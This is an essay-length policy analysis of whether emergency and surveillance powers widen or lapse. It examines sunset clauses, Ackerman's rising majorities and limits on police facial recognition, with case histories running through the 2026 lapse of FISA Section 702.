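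Refused requests are even easier to forget. Stone notes that in 1798 Congress rejected proposals harsher than the Sedition Act, including one that did not recognise truth as a defence. In 1917 it passed a much milder Espionage Act than the Wilson administration had proposed, and Wilson himself rejected calls to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. All three count against the idea that governments in a crisis get whatever they ask for. But a refusal can also be temporary. In the late 1930s the House of Representatives voted down a committee to investigate un-American propaganda, then created one a year later as the situation in Europe worsened.

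Stone's cases have the opposite bias. They are famous because Americans came to condemn them, so a list of them will show retreat and regret. Few historians would consider a restriction excessive if people had got used to it, so it might never make the list. To avoid both biases, a researcher would have to start with every power a legislature granted in a certain period and follow each one to the present.

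### The case for a wider rule

Some powers persist or grow because they work. A police chief asking for a longer list of offences could argue that lawmakers wrote the first list before any force had much experience of live facial recognition, so they had to guess what it would do. After several years of use, her officers know how often it picks out the wrong person, what happened to the people they stopped by mistake, and how many wanted suspects they found. If those results are good, she can argue that the first list was too narrow and that nobody would write it the same way today. A narrow list also harms some victims of crime, such as a woman whose attacker walked past a camera that officers could not use to look for him, even if no statistic records that harm. If a government then promises a longer list in its manifesto, wins the election and passes the change after an open debate, the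 exception has widened because voters wanted it to. British police already argue that the technology works when they cite arrests from live facial recognition.

Posner and Vermeule (2004) make a general version of the argument from experience in *Emergencies and Political Change*. The 2001 attacks showed that airline security rested on the false assumptions that hijackers would not choose to die and could not fly a plane. They also showed that better security could save thousands of lives, rather than the hundreds planners had assumed. People who then accepted tighter security and a moderate loss of civil liberties may simply have redone the calculation with better information.

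Vermeule (2008) asks whether the executive gets more power after an attack than rational legislators would provide. If the ideal amount of new power is greater than zero, an increase alone does not show that anything went wrong. For facial recognition, the question would be whether a parliament would have added the offence if it had known the rate of false alerts, the number of people scanned and the arrests that officers could not have made otherwise. Arrest totals alone can't settle that, because police would have found some of the suspects anyway.

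Supporters of the argument from evidence also have to count bad results. If good trials are a reason to lengthen the list, then a year of wrongful stops, or an offence for which the system never found anyone, is a reason to shorten it. If a government responds only to the good results, evidence can lengthen the list but never shorten it, which is the kind of ratchet mechanism that Posner and Vermeule say is missing.

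Posner and Vermeule also point out that emergencies have left behind some changes that few people would want to reverse. The American Civil War led to the end of slavery and the Great Depression to social security, and countries have often extended the vote during or after wars because soldiers demanded it. A ratchet prevents a return to the old state of affairs, they argue, but sometimes the old state of affairs should change. These examples help the police chief less than they seem to, because the changes mostly gave rights or benefits to large groups who then defended them, while a surveillance power burdens people who may not know that it affects them.

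They are also generous in thinking that emergencies improve politics by making people pay more attention to public affairs and the common good. Ni Aolain, in *Terror Conflated?*, a critical review of *Terror in the Balance*, notes that Britain's 1974 anti-terrorism act and the USA Patriot Act of 2001 were huge laws that legislatures produced within days or weeks. Voters may well be more attentive in a crisis, but legislators have little chance to study laws passed that quickly.

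### Powers that end in name

In her reply to Posner and Vermeule, Fionnuala Ni Aolain, who wrote a book on emergency powers with Oren Gross, develops his argument that barriers between emergency law and normal law fail. In her view, practices pass between the two systems, and officials keep what they learned in an emergency after it ends. Her example is Britain's Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, which had a lasting effect on cabinet government and which Britain exported to its colonies. Gross would respond to a list of lapsed powers by asking where their content went. France, for instance, ended a state of emergency in 2017 after moving several of its powers into ordinary law, so a count that recorded only the end of the emergency would miss those powers.

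Ni Aolain goes further and says that all substantive research finds that emergency powers persist. That is too confident, because scholars of emergency law have mostly studied powers that drew their attention, and powers that ended quietly are less likely to do so. Still, a researcher should record a power as ended only after checking that no other law now grants it.

Even a full reversal of an emergency measure can come late. In February 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas, and over the next eight months 120,000 people of Japanese descent had to leave their homes on the west coast. Two-thirds of them were American citizens. The government held them in camps for three years without charges or hearings, and in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the policy by six votes to three. A formal apology and reparations came in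 1988. Stone himself says that losing one's freedom for several years matters even if the law later recovers.

The decision also outlasted the camps. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the court's reasoning would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. After the 2001 attacks, White House lawyers cited the case as a precedent when they discussed racial profiling, according to Dycus (2019) in *Requiem for Korematsu*. The Supreme Court repudiated it in 2018, though Dycus adds "sort of", and Jacobson (2021) argues in *Pressure on the Trigger Will Now Fire the Weapon* that the court did not overrule it.

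Surveillance is harder to end than detention. A camp costs money every day, its inmates have families and lawyers who want them out, and everyone can see when it is empty. A database costs little to keep and does no obvious harm, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have deleted it. During the Second World War, Biddle told J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that he had no legal justification for keeping his list of supposedly subversive citizens and must not use it for any purpose. Hoover renamed the project, told his agents to continue it, and warned them not to mention it outside the bureau.

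Live facial recognition falls somewhere between the two. A police force that works from vans can stop in an afternoon, and people will notice that the vans have gone. When the software runs on fixed street cameras, people on the pavement can't see whether the matching is switched off, because the cameras stay up for other uses.

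## The view that the design of an exception decides

Some legal scholars think that whether an exception widens depends mainly on how lawmakers designed it, including who has to act for a power to continue, how many votes that takes, and who can see how officials have used it. They accept that frightened governments ask for more power and that agencies like to keep what they have.

The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman offers the most detailed scheme of this kind. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) agrees with Gross that emergency measures have "a habit of continuing well beyond their time of necessity", but unlike Gross he thinks a constitution can prevent this. He proposes one that lets the government act fast after a terrorist attack, above all by detaining people without the usual evidence, and then makes those powers harder to extend with each vote.

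### Ackerman's rising majorities

Under Ackerman's scheme, the government may declare an emergency only after an actual attack that kills many civilians and threatens more of the same. He rejects "clear and present danger" as a trigger because security services always describe threats as serious, in secret reports that outsiders can't check. He also decides against a fixed minimum, such as a thousand deaths, and relies on legislators to rebuke a president who declares an emergency without good cause.

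After the declaration, the government acts alone for a week, or for two at most if the legislature is not sitting. The powers then lapse unless a simple majority approves them, which keeps them going for two or three months. After that, each renewal lasts two months and needs 60 percent, then 70 percent, then 80 percent every time. In a parliament of 400 members who all vote, with two months for the first approval, the rule works like this:

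| Time since the first vote | Share needed | Votes needed | Opponents who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | more than 50% | 201 | 200 |
| 2 months | 60% | 240 | 161 |
| 4 months | 70% | 280 | 121 |
| 6 months, then every 2 months | 80% | 320 | 81 |

After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare a new one falls in the same steps by which it rose. Otherwise a government could let its powers lapse on Monday and regain them on Tuesday with a simple majority.

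The rule addresses legislators' fear of blame. Right after an attack, few dare to oppose the government, and their votes would make no difference. Six months later, a member who has voted for the emergency several times can vote to end it without looking weak, and only about one member in five has to do so. A government that will soon need opposition votes also has a reason to use its powers sparingly.

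Ackerman may be too hopeful about those members, since they would take the blame for the next attack if they ended an emergency. He argues that enough of them exist by citing the American Civil Liberties Union's scorecard for the House of Representatives that passed the USA Patriot Act. On it, 115 of the 435 members had sided with the organisation on 80 percent of the issues, and 88 votes are enough to defeat a measure that needs 80 percent. But that House passed the Act by an overwhelming margin.

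South Africa has the closest existing rule. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely by itself. A 70 percent rule would have left it 14 votes short. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and one 60-day extension, after which the emergency must end. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law if the danger persists.

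Rising majority requirements also give a government a stronger motive to hide embarrassing facts from the members whose votes it needs. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents and a duty to report to their colleagues before each vote.

The scheme doesn't transfer easily to police exceptions. Kidnappings happen every year, so a law that needed an 80 percent vote every two months to keep allowing searches for kidnapped children would soon lapse, even if the police had never misused it. The scheme would better suit a temporary permission, such as scanning crowds in one city after a bombing. A parliament could also borrow the principle by requiring a 60 percent vote to add an offence to a list.

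The rule also has to rank above ordinary law. Ackerman concedes that an amendment to the US Constitution is out of reach and suggests putting much of his design into a statute. But a majority that fell short of the 60 percent needed for a renewal could then try to repeal the statute that sets that threshold.

### What an expiry date changes

A sunset clause is a much simpler device, and legislatures use it far more often. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law differs formally from a permanent one only in that it lapses if nobody acts. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, argued that this difference matters because the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law without an expiry date.

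Suppose the House of Representatives wants to end a surveillance power, while the Senate and the president want to keep it. A permanent power would continue, because repeal also needs the Senate's votes, but a power that expires this year would end unless the House voted to renew it. The House can therefore demand something in return for its votes, such as a warrant requirement. This leverage is much weaker where a government controls a disciplined majority in parliament, as is common in Britain and Australia, because the government expects to win the renewal vote.

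An expiry date should also bring out information. Alexander Hamilton used this argument to defend the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution. He argued that legislators would have to debate the army again and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would rouse the public if the majority went too far. An agency that wants its power renewed also has a reason to show what the power has achieved. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits an expiry date with making Congress settle the dispute over the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, sees the same benefit in the repeated renewals of Section 702, an American surveillance law.

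Gersen thinks temporary laws are better when the first decision is likely to be wrong and worse when it is likely to be right. Lawmakers seem likely to get the first decision wrong when they act just after an attack, or when they regulate a technology that few police forces have used.

### Why an expiry date may backfire

The American legal scholar Emily Berman argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that sunset clauses in counterterrorism law do the opposite of what their supporters intend. In her account, legislators who worry about a harsh law vote for it because it will expire. When the date arrives, the world has not changed in the way they assumed, and the president still dominates counterterrorism policy, so Congress renews the law without seriously re-examining it. A mistaken law that might not have passed without the sunset clause then becomes permanent.

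Her argument depends on how much easier it is to pass a law with an expiry date. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports a study by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. Of the bills with an expiry date, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. The two kinds of bill probably differed in other ways, but Fagan and Bilgel still estimated from their model that adding an expiry date raised the chance of passage by about 60 percent.

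Suppose a surveillance bill has a 50 percent chance of passing as a permanent law, and an expiry date raises this by 60 percent, to 80 percent. If the legislature renews nine in ten such powers, the chance that the power is in force after the date is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so the members who insisted on the date have made a lasting power more likely. The date makes a lasting power less likely only if the renewal rate is below 62.5 percent, assuming that nobody would have repealed the permanent version. But if a frightened legislature would have passed the bill anyway, the date can't make it more likely to pass and may shorten the life of the power. Berman's paradox therefore applies to bills whose passage is in doubt.

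Underhill and Ayres also ran an experiment that only partly supports the idea that expiry dates make people more willing to accept a law. They asked 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance, some with an expiry date and some without. The date did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were not legislators, and none of the laws concerned terrorism.

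Australia's experience is closer to Berman's account. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, counted only two federal anti-terrorism laws with a sunset clause. One, from 2003, let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, obtain warrants to compel people to answer questions and to hold them for up to seven days. The opposition supported it only with a three-year expiry date, which its leader called a "test run". But Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, report that parliament then renewed the powers for ten years, although its own committee had recommended five, and in 2014 added three more years before the next scheduled review. They also note that the original bill would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention. Long debate and several committee inquiries led to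 the removal of those provisions before the law passed, so the expiry date did not stop legislators from examining the bill closely the first time.

A renewal vote can also be a formality. In October 2016 the British House of Commons agreed without debate to continue the home secretary's power to impose restrictions on terrorism suspects, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Even a debated renewal can fail as a check if the government interprets the law in secret. When Congress extended parts of the Patriot Act in 2011, Berman (2011), in *Fool Me Once…*, warned that the law's actual meaning might differ from what its text suggested. If officials have widened a power through a secret interpretation, legislators who renew the text renew the wider power without knowing it.

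Temporary powers can also acquire defenders. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, describes how a large American subsidy, meant as a local fix for a temporary problem, grew until it was exceedingly difficult to repeal. She still thinks that careful design can offset this. Underhill and Ayres suggest a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. But if a good result renews the law automatically, inertia again helps to preserve the power, and much depends on who does the evaluation.

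### Written limits and the people who apply them

Ackerman doubts that written limits restrain a government unless another institution must approve its actions first. "Lawyers are cheap", he writes, and a president can always find good ones to stretch the words. The same doubt applies to the limits in facial recognition laws.

With a closed list, an exception should widen only by public vote, because police who want to search for a new kind of suspect have to ask the legislature. The exception can still widen through a series of small additions, or without any addition if one entry is broad. For example, the AI Act's entry on criminal organisations may let detectives search for a minor drug courier because he works for a gang.

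A penalty threshold excludes petty crime with a single number, but that number usually refers to the maximum sentence, which reflects the worst version of an offence. If the maximum for burglary is ten years, or a parliament later raises it that far, a four-year threshold admits every burglary, including one by a teenager who took a bicycle from a garage. A list of offences and a threshold together are stronger than either alone, because an offence must pass both.

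Prior independent authorisation requires someone with no stake in the investigation to agree before the police act. But the judge hears only the police side and may come to approve everything. Approval rates are a poor test of this, because judges who grant 98 of 100 requests may be approving them without scrutiny, or the police may have learned not to submit weak ones. The offences in the requests are better evidence, because careful judges should discourage requests for minor cases. Judges can also check a concrete fact, such as whether there is a warrant for a named robber, more easily than a forecast of an attack based on secret intelligence.

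An urgent procedure reduces pressure on the ordinary rule, because police who had to wait for a judge while a kidnapper drove away would either break the rule or campaign against it. The procedure fails when police routinely treat deployments as urgent. The AI Act gives them 24 hours to request authorisation, so a six-hour van deployment may be over before they ask a judge, and a refusal would then come too late to prevent the scan.

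### Counts, reviews and consequences

Published counts should show when an exception is being used more widely, but they fail if officials leave out the offences, if nobody reacts to rising numbers, or if the government can ignore the rule requiring publication. Ackerman found only one constitution, Ethiopia's, that tackles the government's control of information in an emergency. It requires a board to publish, within a month, the names of everyone arrested under emergency powers and the reasons for their arrest. Ackerman mentions this example with some embarrassment because Ethiopia's claim to be a democracy is doubtful.

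Independent evaluation should give legislators evidence that doesn't come from the agency using the power. Australia has an Independent National Security Legislation Monitor for this purpose. In 2012 the Monitor, Bret Walker, concluded that no real or hypothetical case required ASIO's detention power, which ASIO had never asked to use. Parliament kept it and adopted only one of his six recommendations for restricting the powers, but two of his three others. According to Blackbourn and McGarrity, it then ordered new reviews, which would allow the major parties to choose whichever findings suited them. When a legislature adopts recommendations selectively, a careful and independent evaluator can help a power to widen.

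Deleting unlawfully obtained data, or excluding it from trials, should remove the benefit of breaking the rules. But a face match can lead officers to a suspect, and they may then build the case on a confession or a search of his flat instead. Exclusion also has little effect when the police want to watch or disrupt people rather than prosecute them. Ackerman proposes compensating innocent detainees from the budget of the body that detained them. A similar rule for false face matches would work even where no case reaches court.

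A ceiling set by higher law, such as a constitution or EU law, stops a national parliament from widening an exception past a fixed point on its own. Under the AI Act, a government that wants to use live facial recognition against shoplifters would have to persuade the EU's legislators to change Annex II. But a ceiling can encourage governments to widen an exception up to the limit, because a minister can describe everything below it as approved by Europe. The Act's national security exclusion also offers a way around the ceiling.

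### What each feature predicts

A cautious parliament is more likely to write a strict exception and less likely to widen it later, so strict exceptions may stay narrow because of the parliament rather than the design. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases in which the design changed while the country, the police and the politics stayed much the same. On this view, for example, Sweden's security service should have used its preventive powers more after parliament lowered the standard of proof in 2015. If each feature has the effect its supporters expect, the record should fit the middle column of the table below.

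| Feature | What the record should show if it works | What it should show if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rising majorities | Emergencies end within about six months unless attacks continue | One party has enough seats to renew alone, or the legislature changes the rule |
| Sunset clause | Some powers lapse, and others return with tighter limits | Nearly all powers return, after short debates and for longer terms |
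| Closed list | Few additions, each after a public vote | A run of additions, or heavy use of the broadest entries |
| Penalty threshold | Police use the power in cases that end in long sentences | Minor cases qualify because the maximum penalty is high or has risen |
| Prior independent authorisation | Requests stay limited to grave cases, and judges narrow some of them | Judges approve requests for lesser and lesser matters |
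| Urgent procedure | Urgent uses stay a small share of the total | The urgent share grows until it is the normal route |
| Published counts | A shift to lesser offences leads to questions and corrections | Numbers rise without reaction, or reports omit the offences |
| Independent evaluation | Legislatures adopt advice to narrow a power as readily as advice to widen it | Legislatures adopt mainly the advice that widens it |
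| Deletion or exclusion of evidence | Courts reject unlawful matches, and police change their practice | Courts admit the evidence, or police obtain the same result by another route |
| Higher legal ceiling | Some national laws stay well below the ceiling and none exceeds it | National laws climb to the ceiling, or governments relabel operations to avoid it |

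## Whether temporary powers end on their sunset date

A sunset clause can limit a power only if legislatures sometimes let it expire. Eight temporary powers have records long enough to check whether they do: two each from Britain and the United States, and one each from Canada, Australia, Germany and France. None concerns facial recognition, but most began as a response to terrorism, one of the purposes for which AI laws allow the police to scan crowds.

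### Britain's two emergency acts

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. Police could hold a suspect without charge for 48 hours, and the home secretary could add five more days. Ministers could also exclude people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, told the Commons that the powers were draconian and unprecedented in peacetime. The powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

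Parliament renewed Britain's 1974 anti-terrorism powers twice in 1975. It then passed replacement acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and approved a routine renewal order each year in between. The 1976 act made it a crime to withhold information about terrorism, the 1984 act let police use the arrest powers against international terrorists as well as Irish ones, and the 1989 act added powers over terrorist money. Parliament also limited exclusion orders to three years from 1984, and the exclusion power lapsed in 1998 when the government left it out of the annual renewal.

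Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the legislation for the government in 1983, recommended removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from the title. Parliament kept the words and the annual votes for another 17 years. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent and broadened the definition of terrorism to cover violence for a religious or ideological cause anywhere in the world. It also moved approval of detention beyond 48 hours from ministers to judges.

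The Coronavirus Act 2020 ended very differently. It became law on 25 March 2020 with a two-year limit on most of its temporary provisions, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Members could only accept or reject the whole package. They voted to keep it by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March, so the votes put little pressure on ministers.

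The UK government gave up parts of the Coronavirus Act 2020 early. A provision letting a single doctor authorise detention under mental health law never came into force in England, and the government dropped it in 2020. Before the act's two years were over, the government also gave up the police power to detain potentially infectious people. When the Crown Prosecution Service first reviewed charges under that power, it found that every one was wrong. Most of what remained expired on its original date in March 2022. Ministers extended a few provisions, mainly on courts and inquests, and some of those later became permanent law.

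The act lapsed on time partly because the government no longer wanted it. The powers that most affected daily life also came from a different law. Ministers had ordered England's lockdowns under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date and can be used in the next epidemic.

### Canada's lapse and revival

After the September 2001 attacks, Canada's Anti-terrorism Act created investigative hearings, in which a judge could compel someone not accused of any crime to answer questions about a terrorism offence. The Act set this power and a new power of preventive arrest to expire after about five years.

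In February 2007 Canada's Conservative government asked the House of Commons to extend two temporary anti-terrorism powers, investigative hearings and preventive arrest. The opposition parties, which held a majority of seats, defeated the motion 159 to 124. The Liberals, who had written the original law in government, voted against the extension. Prosecutors had tried to use the hearing power once, in the 1985 Air India bombing case. The Supreme Court upheld the power, but the hearing never took place.

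The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and brought the powers back, with a new five-year limit, in the Combating Terrorism Act. The House passed it by 183 to 93 in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police announced arrests over a plot against a passenger train. In 2019 a Liberal majority repealed investigative hearings but kept a form of preventive arrest.

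A later parliament can restore a power that has lapsed. But the 2007 vote kept investigative hearings out of the law for six years, and the government had to win an election before it could restore them.

### Australia's questioning powers

Parliament gave ASIO's questioning and detention powers a three-year limit in 2003, then extended them for ten years at the first renewal in 2006. The government accepted the short limit in 2003 because it needed other parties' votes in the Senate. From July 2005 it controlled both houses.

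ASIO obtained 16 warrants to question people between 2003 and 2010, and none for the rest of the decade. In 2014 parliament still extended both powers to 2018 and relaxed the rule that made questioning a last resort. It passed further short extensions in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

A new law in December 2020 finally abolished the detention power, which ASIO had never used, and widened the questioning power, which ASIO wanted. Questioning had covered only terrorism. The law extended it to espionage and foreign interference, lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14 in cases of politically motivated violence, and let the attorney-general issue warrants without an independent authority's approval. In July 2025 the government introduced two bills, one to extend the questioning power to March 2027 and another to remove its expiry date.

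### Germany's slow route to permanence

Germany's Counterterrorism Act took effect in January 2002 and let the intelligence services demand customer information from banks, airlines, and telephone and postal companies. The Bundestag limited these powers to five years and required an evaluation before any renewal.

The first renewal, in January 2007, extended the powers beyond terrorism to domestic extremist movements that promote violence. The second, in 2011, removed the power to obtain postal records, which the services had hardly used, but added access to flight-booking systems and to basic details of bank accounts. The third, in 2015, extended the powers to January 2021 without changing them. In November 2020, the Bundestag removed the time limit.

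Germany set expiry dates, evaluated the power and amended it at each stage, which is most of what supporters of sunset clauses ask for. The power still became wider and permanent. The evaluations led to one clear cut, the removal of postal records, but the services had little to lose from it.

### France's emergency and the law that followed

A 1955 French law allows the government to declare a state of emergency for twelve days, after which only parliament can extend it. President François Hollande declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Interior ministry officials could then order home searches and house arrests without asking a judge first. Within weeks they had put 24 climate activists under house arrest to keep them away from protests during the UN climate conference in Paris. The activists had no connection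 with terrorism, so this widened how the powers were used, although the 1955 law had never mentioned terrorism.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. The first extension, a week after the attacks, broadened the grounds for house arrest but removed an old power to censor the press. The third, in May 2016, dropped the power to search homes, which officials were using much less by then. On the morning of 14 July, Hollande said he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency for six more months, restored the power to search homes and let police copy data from phones and computers they found. The next extension, in December, limited house arrest to twelve months but allowed it to be prolonged.

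France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that moved four emergency powers into ordinary law: setting up security zones around events, closing places of worship, restricting individuals' movements, and searching homes. Each new version was narrower. Officials could use the last three only to prevent terrorism, a judge had to approve a search beforehand, and a person under restrictions could still travel within his own town. The four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament first moved that date to July 2021 and then abolished it, by which time the temporary phase, including the emergency, had lasted almost six years. Parliament later set an expiry date for camera-analysis software as well.

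### The Patriot Act's sixteen temporary provisions

Congress passed the USA Patriot Act in October 2001 and set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In December 2005 senators blocked a long renewal, and Congress passed two short extensions while it negotiated. A law passed in March 2006 made 14 of the 16 permanent.

The two provisions that stayed temporary were the most disputed. Section 215 let the FBI obtain a court order for business records, and the other provision allowed "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to the next. Congress tightened both, for instance by giving recipients of a records order a way to challenge it. It also set them to expire at the same time as the "lone wolf" power, added in 2004, which allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorist without proof of a link to any group. After several short extensions, Congress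 renewed all three unchanged in May 2011 for four years.

Section 215 was the law behind the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed in 2013. Congress did not renew the provisions by their next expiry date, 1 June 2015. A day later it passed the USA Freedom Act, which placed new limits on the collection and extended the provisions to December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. A spending law then added three months.

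The provisions expired on 15 March 2020, after nearly two decades of renewals. The House had passed a renewal, but the Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, knew it would fail in his chamber, so he put forward a 77-day extension with no reforms. The Senate passed it without debate, but the House had already left town, as the digital rights group EFF recounted. On 15 May the Senate voted 80 to 16 to restore the provisions until December 2023, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two houses never agreed on a text.

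The lapse had only limited effects. The Justice Department told two senators in a letter that the law on business records and roving wiretaps had gone back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. The FBI therefore kept the older records power, which covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. It can also still use the expired versions for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the sunset date. For example, the FBI could use them for years in an inquiry it opened into an armed group in 2018.

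### Section 702, from enactment to lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the US law that has come up for renewal most often in recent years. It lets American intelligence agencies collect from American companies the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each person.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) grew out of a temporary law. After 2001 the Bush administration collected communications between Americans and suspected terrorists abroad without the court orders that FISA required, until the press exposed the programme in 2005. In 2007 the special court that supervises FISA surveillance insisted on approving every target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a 180-day law. According to the Congressional Research Service's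 *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), that act expired in February 2008, and five months later Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which contained Section 702.

Under Section 702, the court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time, in a document called a certification. The agencies then choose the targets themselves. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview from the website anoni.net, cites a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can later search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and these searches have been the main dispute at every renewal since 2013.

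Congress has voted on a full-length term four times, with less support in the Senate after 2012:

| Law | New end date | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment, July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | 293–129 | 69–28 |
| Renewal, December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | 301–118 | 73–23 |
| Renewal, January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | 256–164 | 65–34 |
| Renewal, April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 273–147 | 60–34 |

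The 2012 renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act changed only its expiry date. Most voters knew nothing about the programme until Edward Snowden disclosed, six months later, how the agencies used it. They knew a good deal by the 2018 renewal, when Congress required court-approved rules for searching the data and limited some FBI searches in ordinary criminal cases. Congress also barred the collection of messages that merely mention a target, though the government could restart this after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

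### The renewal of 2024

Congress could not agree on another renewal of Section 702 before the extension to December 2023 ran out, so it added four months through the annual defence bill. The House passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act on 12 April 2024. The Senate approved it shortly after the midnight deadline on 19 April, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On* recounts, leaving a gap too short to matter. The act's two-year term was the shortest of any full renewal up to then.

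The act made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit*. Some expanded surveillance powers and others restricted them. Among the restrictions, FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and must write down the facts that justify the search. The act banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as a threat to life. Searches for politicians or journalists need the approval of the FBI's deputy director. Congress also removed the government's option to restart collecting messages that mention a target.

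However, the act also widened the section in at least three ways. One change added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence, which lets agencies target foreigners for information about the production or financing of cocaine and opioids. The old definition already covered anything related to national defence or foreign affairs, so this was not a shift from terrorism to ordinary crime, but it did add a subject closer to everyday policing. Another change required procedures that allow searches on every foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. Officials had previously believed they could not search the data merely to vet travellers.

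The third widening expanded who must hand over data. Until 2024 the duty applied to companies that provided communication or computing services. The act extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. EFF links the change to a 2023 ruling in which the FISA appeals court refused to treat one unnamed company as a covered provider. *The New York Times* identified the company as a data centre. Congress thus removed a limit that judges had just enforced, in the same law that restricted the FBI.

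FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The 2024 act can't explain the whole decline, because it wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. But a statutory rule is harder to drop than an internal one, such as the Justice Department's old guidelines on political surveillance.

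### April to June 2026

Congress was still divided over whether to require a warrant for these searches as the next deadline, 20 April 2026, approached. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-84* (2026), signed on 18 April, moved the deadline to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The bill raised the penalties for abuse but did not require a warrant, and the Senate wouldn't take it up in time. On 30 April both houses agreed on another stopgap, which moved the deadline to 12 June. The House vote was 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

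According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, there were signs of progress by early June towards a three-year extension of Section 702 with moderate reforms. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where Republicans who wanted changes to the law also defected, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). A House bill would have extended the law by three weeks, to 2 July, under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. On 11 June the House failed to pass an extension and left for a recess.

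Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (EPIC, 2026) called it the first lapse since 2008, which is right if the gap in April 2024 doesn't count.

The lapse is ambiguous evidence for sunset clauses. Most members of Congress had not concluded that the power was unnecessary, and an unpopular appointment influenced the timing more than any review of the power's results. But the deadline gave the Democrats alarmed by Pulte their leverage, because they could not have passed a repeal through a Republican Congress.

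### A power that outlived its law

Collection continued much as before the day after the lapse. The FISA court had approved the latest certification in March 2026, and under the 2008 act's transition rules, an order in force when the section expires remains valid until its own end date. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the March 2026 order ends on 17 March 2027.

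Some members of Congress feared that companies would stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why those companies would probably lose in court. Companies keep Section 702's protection from lawsuits for existing orders, and the court can still punish a company that refuses to comply. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public. When the court faced a similar question in 2008, after the Protect America Act expired, it held that orders issued before the expiry remained binding.

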